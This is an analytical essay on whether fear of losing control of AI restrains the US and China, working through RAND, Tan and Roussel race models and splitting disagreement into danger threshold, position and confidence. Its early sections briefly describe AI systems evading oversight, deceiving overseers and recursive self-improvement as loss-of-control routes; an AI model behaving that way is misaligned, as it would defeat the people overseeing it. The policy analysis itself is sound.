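# How rival states' estimates of AI danger differ: threshold, position and confidence

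## Why would fear of a shared disaster restrain rival states?

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each has economic and military reasons to stay ahead of the other. Economists and scholars of international relations have asked whether both could be slowed by the fear that a sufficiently capable system would escape human control and ruin both countries, whichever one built it. Holding back for this reason is called shared-fate restraint. It requires no goodwill between the two governments, since each acts to protect itself. But it depends on what each believes about the danger, and governments can differ over how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, how close existing systems are to that point, and how sure anyone can be of either.

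### A cost that falls on everyone

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, treats it as a hypothesized malfunction. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarizes it as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control is expensive at best. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the reviewers think this could happen if systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

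Most writers who worry about a shared disaster have in mind AI systems more capable than today's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and describes several ways people could lose control of it. Companies and armed forces could come to rely so heavily on automated decisions that switching the systems off would do too much harm. One person could deliberately release a powerful system without safeguards. The route that matters most for a race between states is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The paper imagines 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and safeguards designed for one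 generation of systems would have to work on successors that nobody had tested.

A runaway superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it, whereas an accident with most weapons harms whoever is nearby. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this danger comes from the same military power that makes the technology attractive. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its builder's survival if nobody controlled it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even a country's allies would have grounds for alarm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this shared danger distinguishes an AI race from earlier arms races. States have long known that they might fall behind a rival or stumble into war, but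 the possibility that the technology itself could defeat both competitors is new. This gives Washington and Beijing a common interest in avoiding the race.

Economists would call a loss of control a public bad, because one party's decision imposes the harm on everyone. The developer would suffer too, unlike a factory owner who pollutes a river far from home, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. But that reason is weaker than the two countries' combined interests would justify, because a government that weighs only its own losses ignores half the damage from a disaster that hurts both equally.

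### Fear of the technology and fear of the rival

A government may also hold back because it expects its rival to attack its AI project, leaving it little to gain from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect any great power to resist another's bid for dominance through superintelligence. The threatened state would first spy on the project, then perhaps secretly corrupt the model's training, launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb them.

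Hendrycks and Khoja explain that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, while sabotage under MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds. Critics at RAND, a US policy research organization, have objected that a determined state might press on regardless, since abandoning the project would leave it about as badly off as having the project wrecked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research.

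The two kinds of restraint depend on different beliefs. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues write, a state can expect to lose its project if any one rival considers the risk unacceptable. Even a developer that is quite confident it can control its system will hesitate if it believes that a rival can find the project and is willing to strike. The rival can have reason to strike even if it does not fear a loss of control, because a superintelligence that obeyed its builder would threaten the rival's survival as much as one that escaped control.

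Fear of a shared disaster can restrain rival states without any threat between them, but only if both believe in the danger. A government that thinks its engineers have the problem under control won't be restrained by this fear, whatever its rival believes. Fear of disaster and fear of a rival's threats can operate together, and a government that fears a loss of control has one more reason to sabotage its rival's work. But evidence of one motive is little evidence of the other, and differences in how states estimate the danger directly affect the fear of disaster.

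### Two games

We can use game theory to ask when fear is enough to restrain rival states. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. Their pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a pair is stable, though it may be bad for both.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Promises do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its word, and would gain most if the other kept to the agreement.

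In a coordination game, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria. A state that holds back alone gets the worst result, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

This is why writers on the subject emphasize common knowledge, meaning something that both sides know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose governments A and B both privately fear the technology, but A suspects that B thinks A does not. B might then race as a precaution. Expecting this, A races too, and they end up in a contest that neither wanted.

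### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, combines both games in one small model. Two countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. They choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to limiting risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Neither can prevent it altogether, so restraint here means building more slowly and carefully.

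The outcome depends on four quantities. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B from adopting the winner's AGI. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, between 0 and 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c. Abraham and colleagues include in c the misuse of AGI and instability between great powers as well as loss of control. One can read c as an expected loss, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 in a disaster counts as 3.

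Consider a country whose rival keeps to the baseline. If it does the same, it can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, and it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The product is the gain from jumping ahead: the improvement in the odds multiplied by what winning is worth over losing. Mutual restraint is stable when the cost is greater than this gain:

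c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Now let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.25, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the expected gain is 2. The dividing line is therefore c = 2. The table gives a country's expected payoff on either side of it.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | With c = 1 | With c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
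| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

With c = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back if its rival is restrained, or 5 and 3 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 6. With c = 3, a country that abandons mutual restraint drops from 6 to 5, so it no longer gains by doing so. But if its rival accelerates, it still does better by accelerating too, which gives it 3 instead of 1. Raising c from 1 to 3 therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which a race remains possible.

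The threshold for c depends on x and B. If an accelerating country were almost certain to beat a slower one (x = 0.05), c would have to exceed 3.6 before restraint became stable. If the loser shared generously in the benefits (B = 8, with x back at 0.25), c would only have to exceed 0.5. Whether fear of disaster restrains governments therefore also depends on their estimates of the size of the prize and the value of a head start.

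Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version where the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn smaller returns from AI along the way. Restraint can then survive even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries agree to keep to the baseline, and a single breach leads both to accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the agreement holds as long as each country can detect a breach by the other and mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than a mutual race.

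### The case that states race anyway

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a much bleaker result: the size of a shared disaster does nothing to deter a race. Tan, a finance scholar, models the decision to deploy a system worth V. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system turns out safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system's goals depart from those of its builders, and each country suffers a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

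- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country compares the two lines to decide whether it would rather lead or follow. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels. As long as the follower's share is below one half, leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D.

For example, if the winner takes everything (S = 0), π = 0.5 and I = 1, each country would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 2. But a leader that counts the expected disaster breaks even only at V = 22 if D is 20, and only at V = 42 if D is 40. Tan calls the range between 2 and the break-even value the suicide region, where rational governments deploy a system from which they expect a net loss. Doubling D widens this region because it raises the break-even value but leaves the lower threshold at 2.

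Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike against a well-armed enemy survives, so only attacking risks the losses of nuclear war, and a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In Tan's AI race, waiting does not protect a country, because the follower also suffers any disaster the leader causes.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same pressure without algebra. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a more than ten percent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton, by comparison, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

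The same cancellation that Tan describes occurs in the RAND model. In the two rows of the table where the rival accelerates, c lowers both payoffs equally, so accelerating is better by 2 however large c is. The models differ in what they assume about the rival. In the revised version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) writes that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, when each can still decide whether to cooperate, while Tan's model describes a race under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

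Tan's conclusion depends on a country having no means of preventing the disaster it fears, in which case fear cannot guide its choice. If its rival would also wait, the comparison changes, because in Tan's equations π rises with the time spent on safety research, so a joint delay makes disaster less likely. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could have a similar effect. A leading country that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time could again weigh the disaster and put safety first. Tan expects this effect to be temporary, because a lagging country that saw its rival approaching deployment might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

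### How much trust restraint needs

Whether fear restrains a government depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe a case where the United States is about to be able to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that cares above all about survival ranks loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. Building carries half the risk of waiting, so the United States builds, even though it takes the danger to humanity seriously. If an inspection agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20 percent to 5, the same government would wait.

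Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the coordination game above. They address people who favour a race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If it would, they argue, the dangers would grow with the advantage. Rivals would have reason to go to war to stop the project. The system would have to improve extremely fast to outclass every other military and AI system, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even success could give unchecked power to the few people who commanded the system, and so endanger democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer restraint if it could count on the other to hold back too.

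Abraham and colleagues take no position on how likely a loss of control is. This leaves a gap in the argument, because restraint stays stable only if the dangers grow fast enough to keep up with the prize. In their RAND example, raising the prize, A, from 10 to 20 raises the cost needed to make restraint stable from 2 to 4.5, so a cost of 3 is no longer enough. They treat the cost and the prize as independent and leave the link between them to future work.

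The more both countries fear a shared disaster, the less they need to trust each other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman hold that verification can be far from perfect if a race would be dangerous enough, and the RAND payoffs are consistent with this. With c = 3, restraint is better than acceleration by 1 if the rival restrains itself and worse by 2 if the rival accelerates, so a country should hold back only if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above two in three. With c = 10, the advantage grows to 8 while the possible loss stays at 2, so a chance above one in five is enough.

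### The assumption of equal perceptions

That last result depends on both countries sharing the same fear. Abraham and colleagues give the two countries the same information and the same perceptions of the benefits and risks, so a single value of c represents what each fears. Their hopeful case, in which the United States and China move from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game, starts with both countries judging that the catastrophic risks outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan's main model also gives both sides the same estimate of the chance that a system is safe.

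Abraham and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their work and give two ways it could fail. Countries may hold private information, for example about their own programmes, or they may judge the same information differently. Better access to each other's laboratories would not by itself resolve the second problem. Rendall and colleagues expect that even governments trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone. If one government puts the harm from a disaster at 3 and the other puts it at 1, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 2, so they are no longer playing the same game.

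## How can a disagreement about AI danger be split into three parts?

The harm a government fears from AI depends on three beliefs: where it thinks the danger begins, how far it thinks its rival has got, and how sure it is of each. A single figure for that harm doesn't show these beliefs separately, but placing them on one scale of AI capability lets us tell them apart.

### One scale for every estimate

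Suppose a single number measured how capable an AI system is. The danger threshold is the level at which a state believes loss of control becomes likely. Position is where a state's current systems stand on the same scale, according to that state or its rival. The margin is the threshold minus the position, or how much room the state believes is left. Confidence is how narrow a range of values the state considers plausible for either estimate. A government that puts the threshold at 100 might consider anything from 60 to 140 plausible, or only 98 to 102.

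Researchers have built rough scales of this kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 tests into one number. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 model a score of about 143, with a 90 percent range from 141 to 144. The score corresponds to position and the range to confidence, but nobody knows where on such an index the danger threshold lies.

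A rival's position has to be a reading on the capability scale. Its distance from danger, or margin, is the threshold minus that position, so calling a country "nearly there" mixes two estimates. Suppose two governments both put a country's systems at 90, but one places the threshold at 100 and the other at 120. The first thinks the systems are 10 points short of danger and the second thinks they are 30 points short. An analyst who recorded these distances as positions would count the same 20-point disagreement twice, once about the threshold and once about position, although the governments agree on what the systems can do. The analyst might then recommend inspecting the country's laboratories, which would not bring the governments any closer to agreement.

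Two governments can also disagree while estimating the same margin. A government that puts the threshold at 100 and the systems' current position at 90 sees 10 points of room, and so does one that puts them at 130 and 120. If a test that both trusted then put the systems at 120, the first government would conclude that they were already 20 points past the threshold, while the second would still see 10 points of room.

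### From estimates to a probability

Best guesses can be wrong, so a government that sees some room left should still allow for a chance that there is none. To calculate this chance, it has to describe how wrong its guesses might be. A common choice is the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which values become less likely the farther they are from the best guess. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve. The true value lies within one standard deviation of the best guess about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95 percent of the time.

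Suppose a state puts the threshold at 100, with a standard deviation of 8, and its rival's position at 90, with a standard deviation of 6. Suppose also that the two estimates are independent, so that an error in one tells us nothing about the error in the other. The estimated margin is 10. Its standard deviation, s, is the square root of the summed variances, where a variance is a standard deviation squared:

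s = √(8² + 6²) = √100 = 10

This is less than 8 + 6 = 14, because the two errors sometimes offset each other. The rival has passed the danger point if the true margin is below zero, and the probability of that is:

Φ((position − threshold) / s)

The fraction in the brackets is the gap between position and threshold, measured in standard deviations. It is negative when the position is below the threshold. The function Φ (the Greek letter phi) converts this number into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies to its left. If position and threshold are equal, the fraction is 0 and half the curve lies to the left, so the probability is 50 percent. At −1 the probability is about 16 percent, at −2 about 2 percent, and at −3 about 0.1 percent. If the best guess puts the rival one standard deviation beyond the threshold, the fraction is +1 and the probability is about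 84 percent.

### One disagreement with three possible causes

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both assess State B's systems. State A uses the estimates above and gets a probability of Φ(−1), or about 16 percent. State B gets about 0.1 percent. Outsiders would hear A warn of a serious danger and B call it remote. B could have reached its figure in any of the three ways shown in the table. The last column gives the probability after a test trusted by both governments has shown that the systems are at exactly 90, which leaves only the threshold uncertain.

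| Estimate | Threshold | Position | s | Chance that the systems are past the threshold | Chance after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 16% | 11% |
| State B with a higher threshold | 120 | 90 | 10 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| State B with a lower position | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| State B with more confidence | 100 | 90 | 3.3 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |

The test ends the disagreement only if B had put its systems at 70. B then learns that it had underrated them, and both governments arrive at 11 percent. If B's threshold is 120, the test confirms B's estimate of its systems and makes B slightly less worried. Only evidence about control could change B's mind, such as experiments on whether people can still monitor and correct systems as they become more capable, or an accident involving a system that B had thought manageable.

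In the last row, B has the same best guesses as A, but its standard deviations are about a third as large. A reading of 90 or an argument for a threshold of 100 would give B no reason to change its estimate, since it already accepts both, but its own record could. If B's analysts had typically missed by 10 points on similar estimates, they would have little reason to trust a value of 3.3 for s. B's extra confidence lowers its probability only because its best guess puts the systems short of the threshold. If its best guess put them past the threshold, the same confidence would raise the probability.

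State A's confidence depends on how uncertain it is about the threshold and about its rival's position, and the larger uncertainty has more effect. If A learned its rival's position exactly, s would fall only from 10 to 8, because A would still be unsure of the threshold. If it learned the threshold exactly, s would fall to 6 and the probability to about 5 percent. A would have to become much surer of both to lower the probability from 16 percent to 0.1 percent through confidence alone.

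A gap this wide can lead the two governments to see different games. The formula also works for forecasts, so suppose the positions in the table are where B's systems would stand if B accelerated. Suppose also that passing the threshold always causes a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 30, and that a slower pace carries no such risk. State A then expects acceleration to lower each country's payoff by about 4.8, while State B expects a loss of about 0.04. With the payoffs used earlier for the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable only if the expected loss exceeds 2. State A therefore sees a coordination game, while State B sees a prisoner's dilemma. The remedy depends on which row of the table describes B.

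### Where a single scale falls short

The formula assumes that a system is safe just below the threshold and dangerous just above it. The danger may instead rise gradually, with the threshold at the middle of a slope. If the chance of losing control follows a cumulative bell curve of width w, the s in the formula becomes √(s² + w²), and the result is the probability of losing control instead of the probability of having passed the threshold. With w = 10, State A's figure rises from 16 to 24 percent. The three versions of State B no longer give the same answer. Its figure rises to about 2 percent if it believes in a higher threshold or a lower position, but to 17 percent if it is only more confident. Differences in confidence matter less when danger rises gradually, because knowing exactly where a system is on the slope does not make that point safe.

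Capability also has many dimensions. A system may be excellent at writing software and poor at long-term planning, and people's ability to control it may depend on a skill that an overall score barely reflects. In late 2026, scientists at two American AI companies disagreed about which scale to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

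The choice of scale can greatly change a model's position and even reverse the ranking of two models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well but score 127 and 149 on a broader measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a capability score of only 137, according to Kaplan's figures as reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit on text prediction would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

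One measure can also show progress that another misses. Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*) examined models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models. A government that tracked its rival by perplexity alone could miss this progress entirely. Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) report that Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty of comparing laboratories in his own post.

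If danger depends on several abilities, a state must estimate a position and a threshold for each one and decide which combinations are dangerous. Suppose that a system has a 16 percent chance of being past the threshold for deceiving its overseers and, independently, a 16 percent chance of being past the threshold for breaking into computers. If either ability is enough for people to lose control, the chance of danger is 1 − 0.84², or about 29 percent. If the system needs both, the chance is 0.16², or about 2.6 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on the position and threshold for each ability and still differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the danger.

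The threshold may depend on safeguards as well as capability. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, and would then set another limit. In the formula, the single threshold becomes a base level plus an allowance for safeguards, so two countries can have different thresholds for identical systems. A government might credit its own engineers with safeguards worth 20 points and its rival's with none. If it thought both countries' systems stood at 90, its distrust of the rival's laboratories would lead it to put the chance of danger at 0.1 percent at home and 16 percent abroad.

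Uncertainty about how well the safeguards work also increases s. If the allowance for safeguards has a standard deviation of 7.5 and its error is independent of the others, s rises from 10 to 12.5 and State A's estimate rises from 16 to 21 percent. Separate measurements could help governments see what they disagree about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI systems carry out and, separately, how well people oversee the company's AI agents.

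Some models have no capability threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make development as safe as possible. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner has raced and zero if it has paused, regardless of the size of its lead. If danger worked this way, governments would have no threshold to disagree about, and would argue instead about how much risk racing adds.

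The errors in the two estimates may also be correlated. For instance, a government may set its threshold by looking at which existing systems are hard to control, and then use the same test to measure its rival. If the test reads too high, it will overstate both numbers, and the errors will partly cancel when the government subtracts one from the other. An official who is complacent in general may set the threshold too high and the rival's position too low, so that both errors exaggerate the margin. For a correlation ρ between the errors, the formula for s becomes:

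s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the threshold and the position. With State A's values of 8 and 6, a correlation of 0.5 reduces s to about 7.2 and the probability to 8 percent. A correlation of −0.5 raises s to about 12.2 and the probability to 21 percent. The systems themselves may add to this problem. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects current methods of checking whether models behave as intended to get worse as models improve. If so, a rival that is further ahead than expected may also face a lower threshold than expected.

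Finally, the bell curve is an assumption. Ben-Haim (2026), in *Asymmetric uncertainty and strategic interaction*, models rivals without using probabilities, because rivals often do not know the probability distributions they face when situations are complex, knowledge is limited and conditions change. The model also allows one rival to face much more uncertainty than the other. Very small probabilities depend most on the assumed curve. If State B knows its best guesses and standard deviations but not the shape of the curve, it can conclude only that a value at least three standard deviations away in a given direction has a probability of at most 10 percent (Cantelli's inequality), which is roughly 75 times the bell curve's figure. The formula is therefore better for comparing the causes of a disagreement than for telling a government that a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

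### Earlier ways of sorting uncertainty

The split into threshold, position and confidence is an analytical device, not an established theory. Officials may not think in these terms, and the formula does not predict what they will do. Formal models of the AI race have so far addressed parts of the same problem. Roussel and colleagues include uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They also include the gap between the leading and the lagging country, but that gap does not show how close either country is to danger. Roussel and colleagues leave to future work the cases where countries are unsure of the gap or disagree about how much harm losing control would cause.

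*Analytic Uncertainty and International Cooperation* (Iida 1993), a study of governments that try to coordinate their economic policies, divides uncertainty differently, into two kinds. Strategic uncertainty concerns the other players and what they want, while analytic uncertainty concerns how the world works and therefore what a policy will lead to. Two finance ministries may trust each other completely and still not know whether a joint tax cut would cause inflation. Uncertainty about the danger threshold is analytic, since it would remain even if each government could read the other's files. A rival's position is harder to classify. The rival keeps part of it secret, but part may be unknown to the rival as well, because developers do not fully understand what their own systems can do.

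*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) distinguishes uncertainty about behaviour, the state of the world and preferences. Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what others are doing, for example whether a country is secretly developing biological weapons after promising not to. Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing the consequences of an action. The paper's example is the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims and nobody knows how much oil there is. Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what other governments want, for example whether a country is arming to defend itself or to expand.

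On this scheme, the danger threshold belongs to the state of the world. The rival's position falls into two categories, because whether the rival has secretly trained a larger model is a matter of behaviour, while what that model can do is a matter of the state of the world. Confidence is not a category, because a government can be more or less sure about anything. The three-part split also has a different purpose. It sorts the ways in which two governments' estimates can differ, whereas Iida and Koremenos and colleagues sort what governments do not know. Two governments may, for example, both be deeply unsure about the threshold without disagreeing about it.

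Koremenos and colleagues separated their categories because they expected them to have different effects. They argued that uncertainty about behaviour often makes cooperation harder, but uncertainty about the state of the world can sometimes make it easier. If this holds for AI, not knowing the threshold could harm restraint less than not knowing what the rival is building. Koremenos and colleagues offered such claims as conjectures, and later tests have given mixed results. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* examined climate negotiations to see whether uncertainty leads governments to create flexible institutions. It found considerable support for the idea, but also significant behaviour and outcomes that did not fit it.

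The three-part split leaves out preferences, which limits what it can explain. Two governments might agree on the threshold, the position and the 16 percent, and still choose differently because one fears defeat by its rival more than a disaster that would ruin both. Better estimates of the danger would not change that government's mind.

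## What happens when rivals place the danger point differently?

If governments disagree about how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, they will also expect different amounts of harm from a race. The RAND model gives both countries the same expected loss, c. Letting each country have its own c shows how closely they must agree about the danger for restraint to be possible.

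### One worried state and one optimist

With the payoffs used earlier (A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25), a state whose rival is holding back does better by accelerating unless it believes c is above 2. Suppose a worried state believes c is 3, an optimistic state believes it is 1, and each knows what the other believes. The table shows the payoff each state expects, given its own estimate of c.

| Worried state's pace | Optimistic state's pace | Worried state's payoff (c = 3) | Optimistic state's payoff (c = 1) |
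|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 1 | 7 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 5 | 3 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 3 | 5 |

The optimistic state faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried state would keep to the baseline if its rival did. But it can see that its rival will accelerate, which leaves it a choice between payoffs of 3 and 1, so it accelerates too. A mutual race is the only equilibrium, even though only one state is optimistic.

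Making the more worried state more afraid would not help, because if its rival races, racing too is better by 2 however large c is. Restraint requires the lower of the two states' estimates to be above 2.

Even the optimist would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so an agreement could benefit both rivals as long as something other than fear kept the optimist from breaking it.

The worried state does worst if it wrongly assumes that its rival shares its fears. It then holds back while the rival accelerates, and it gets a payoff of 1.

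### From a threshold to an expected loss

The danger threshold affects these payoffs through c, the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, as before, that acceleration would take the leading systems to 90 on the capability scale, that the margin has a standard deviation of 10 and that a disaster would reduce each country's payoff by 30. A government that puts the threshold at 103 estimates about a 10 percent chance of disaster and an expected loss of about 3. One that puts it at 108 estimates about a 4 percent chance and an expected loss of about 1. The dividing line, an expected loss of 2, corresponds to a threshold of about 105.

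A gap of only five points, half the standard deviation, can therefore put two governments in different games if the dividing line falls between their estimates. Otherwise, even a much larger gap may make no difference. Governments that put the threshold at 120 and 160 disagree by 40 points, but both expect so little harm that they race. If they put it at 60 and 100, both expect losses well above 2, and mutual restraint is stable.

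### A race in which pausing alone can help

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a state that holds back alone does not reduce the danger, since both countries bear the loss if either accelerates. One state's caution can reduce the danger in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the chance of disaster depends on how safely the winner has worked. A state that pauses instead of racing towards superintelligence is less likely to win, but if it does win there is no disaster.

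A safe win is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each state loses C, measured in multiples of the prize. The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It equals 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race. Racing also makes a state faster. How much this improves its odds depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

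Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 percent of the time.

If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has a 50 percent chance of the prize and faces no danger. If it races instead, it has a 69.5 percent chance of winning safely and a 12.3 percent chance of disaster. Racing adds 19.5 percentage points to its chance of the prize and 12.3 points to its risk of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good.

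If the rival races, a state that also races has a 42.5 percent chance of a safe win and a 15 percent chance of disaster. If it pauses, those figures fall to 18.2 and 12.3 percent. Pausing lowers its chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points but its chance of disaster by only 2.74, so it is worthwhile only if a disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

These two cutoffs come from general formulas. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

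C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1

and pauses against a racing rival if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^b − 1) × q − 1

where b = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by racing and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues use the cutoffs to distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What is stable | Value of C, if the states are level and agree on it |
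|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | From about 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the trailing state races | Requires one state to be ahead |

Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs about C to future work, so the cases below extend their model. Suppose the worried state puts C at 5 and the optimist puts it at 1. The optimist's estimate is below both cutoffs, so that state races whatever its rival does. The worried state would pause if its rival did, but 5 is too low for it to pause alone, so both race. This matches the result in the RAND model.

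If the worried state puts C at 10, its estimate is above both cutoffs, so it pauses even though the optimist races. The decision is close, since it expects −1.04 from pausing and −1.08 from racing. Its pause lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to 12.3 percent, because the less careful optimist now wins 82 percent of the time. The optimist expects 0.57, more than the 0.5 it would expect from a mutual pause. Roussel and colleagues find that a state pauses alone only when it has a lead, but when the two states' beliefs differ, one can pause alone even when neither leads.

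The states may also agree on how bad a disaster would be and disagree about its likelihood, which is where a dispute over the threshold would show up most directly. In the original model, the same number sets both the risk of racing and the speed it brings. If we keep the speed as it was and let each state have its own estimate of the risk, r, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival when

r(1 + C) ≥ 0.388

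The left-hand side adds 1 to C because a disaster also destroys the prize. Suppose both states put C at 5, but one estimates a 15 percent chance of disaster from racing and the other estimates 5 percent. The left-hand side is 0.9 for the first state and 0.3 for the second, so the second state races. With a standard deviation of 10, these two probabilities correspond to thresholds about six points apart.

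Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite researchers' open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. If governments' beliefs differ, however, the less worried government's estimate usually matters most. That estimate can stay the same while average concern rises, and American polls are weak evidence of it if the less worried government is outside the United States.

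### Which side is the optimist?

The same two beliefs can lead to different results if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice (a capability gap of 0.2 in the model). The leader then pauses when its rival does, even if it sees no harm in a disaster beyond losing the prize (C = 0). Racing would raise its chance of winning only from 88 to 97 percent, and 15 percent of those wins would end in a disaster that destroyed the prize. When the rival races, the leader pauses if C is above about 1.4.

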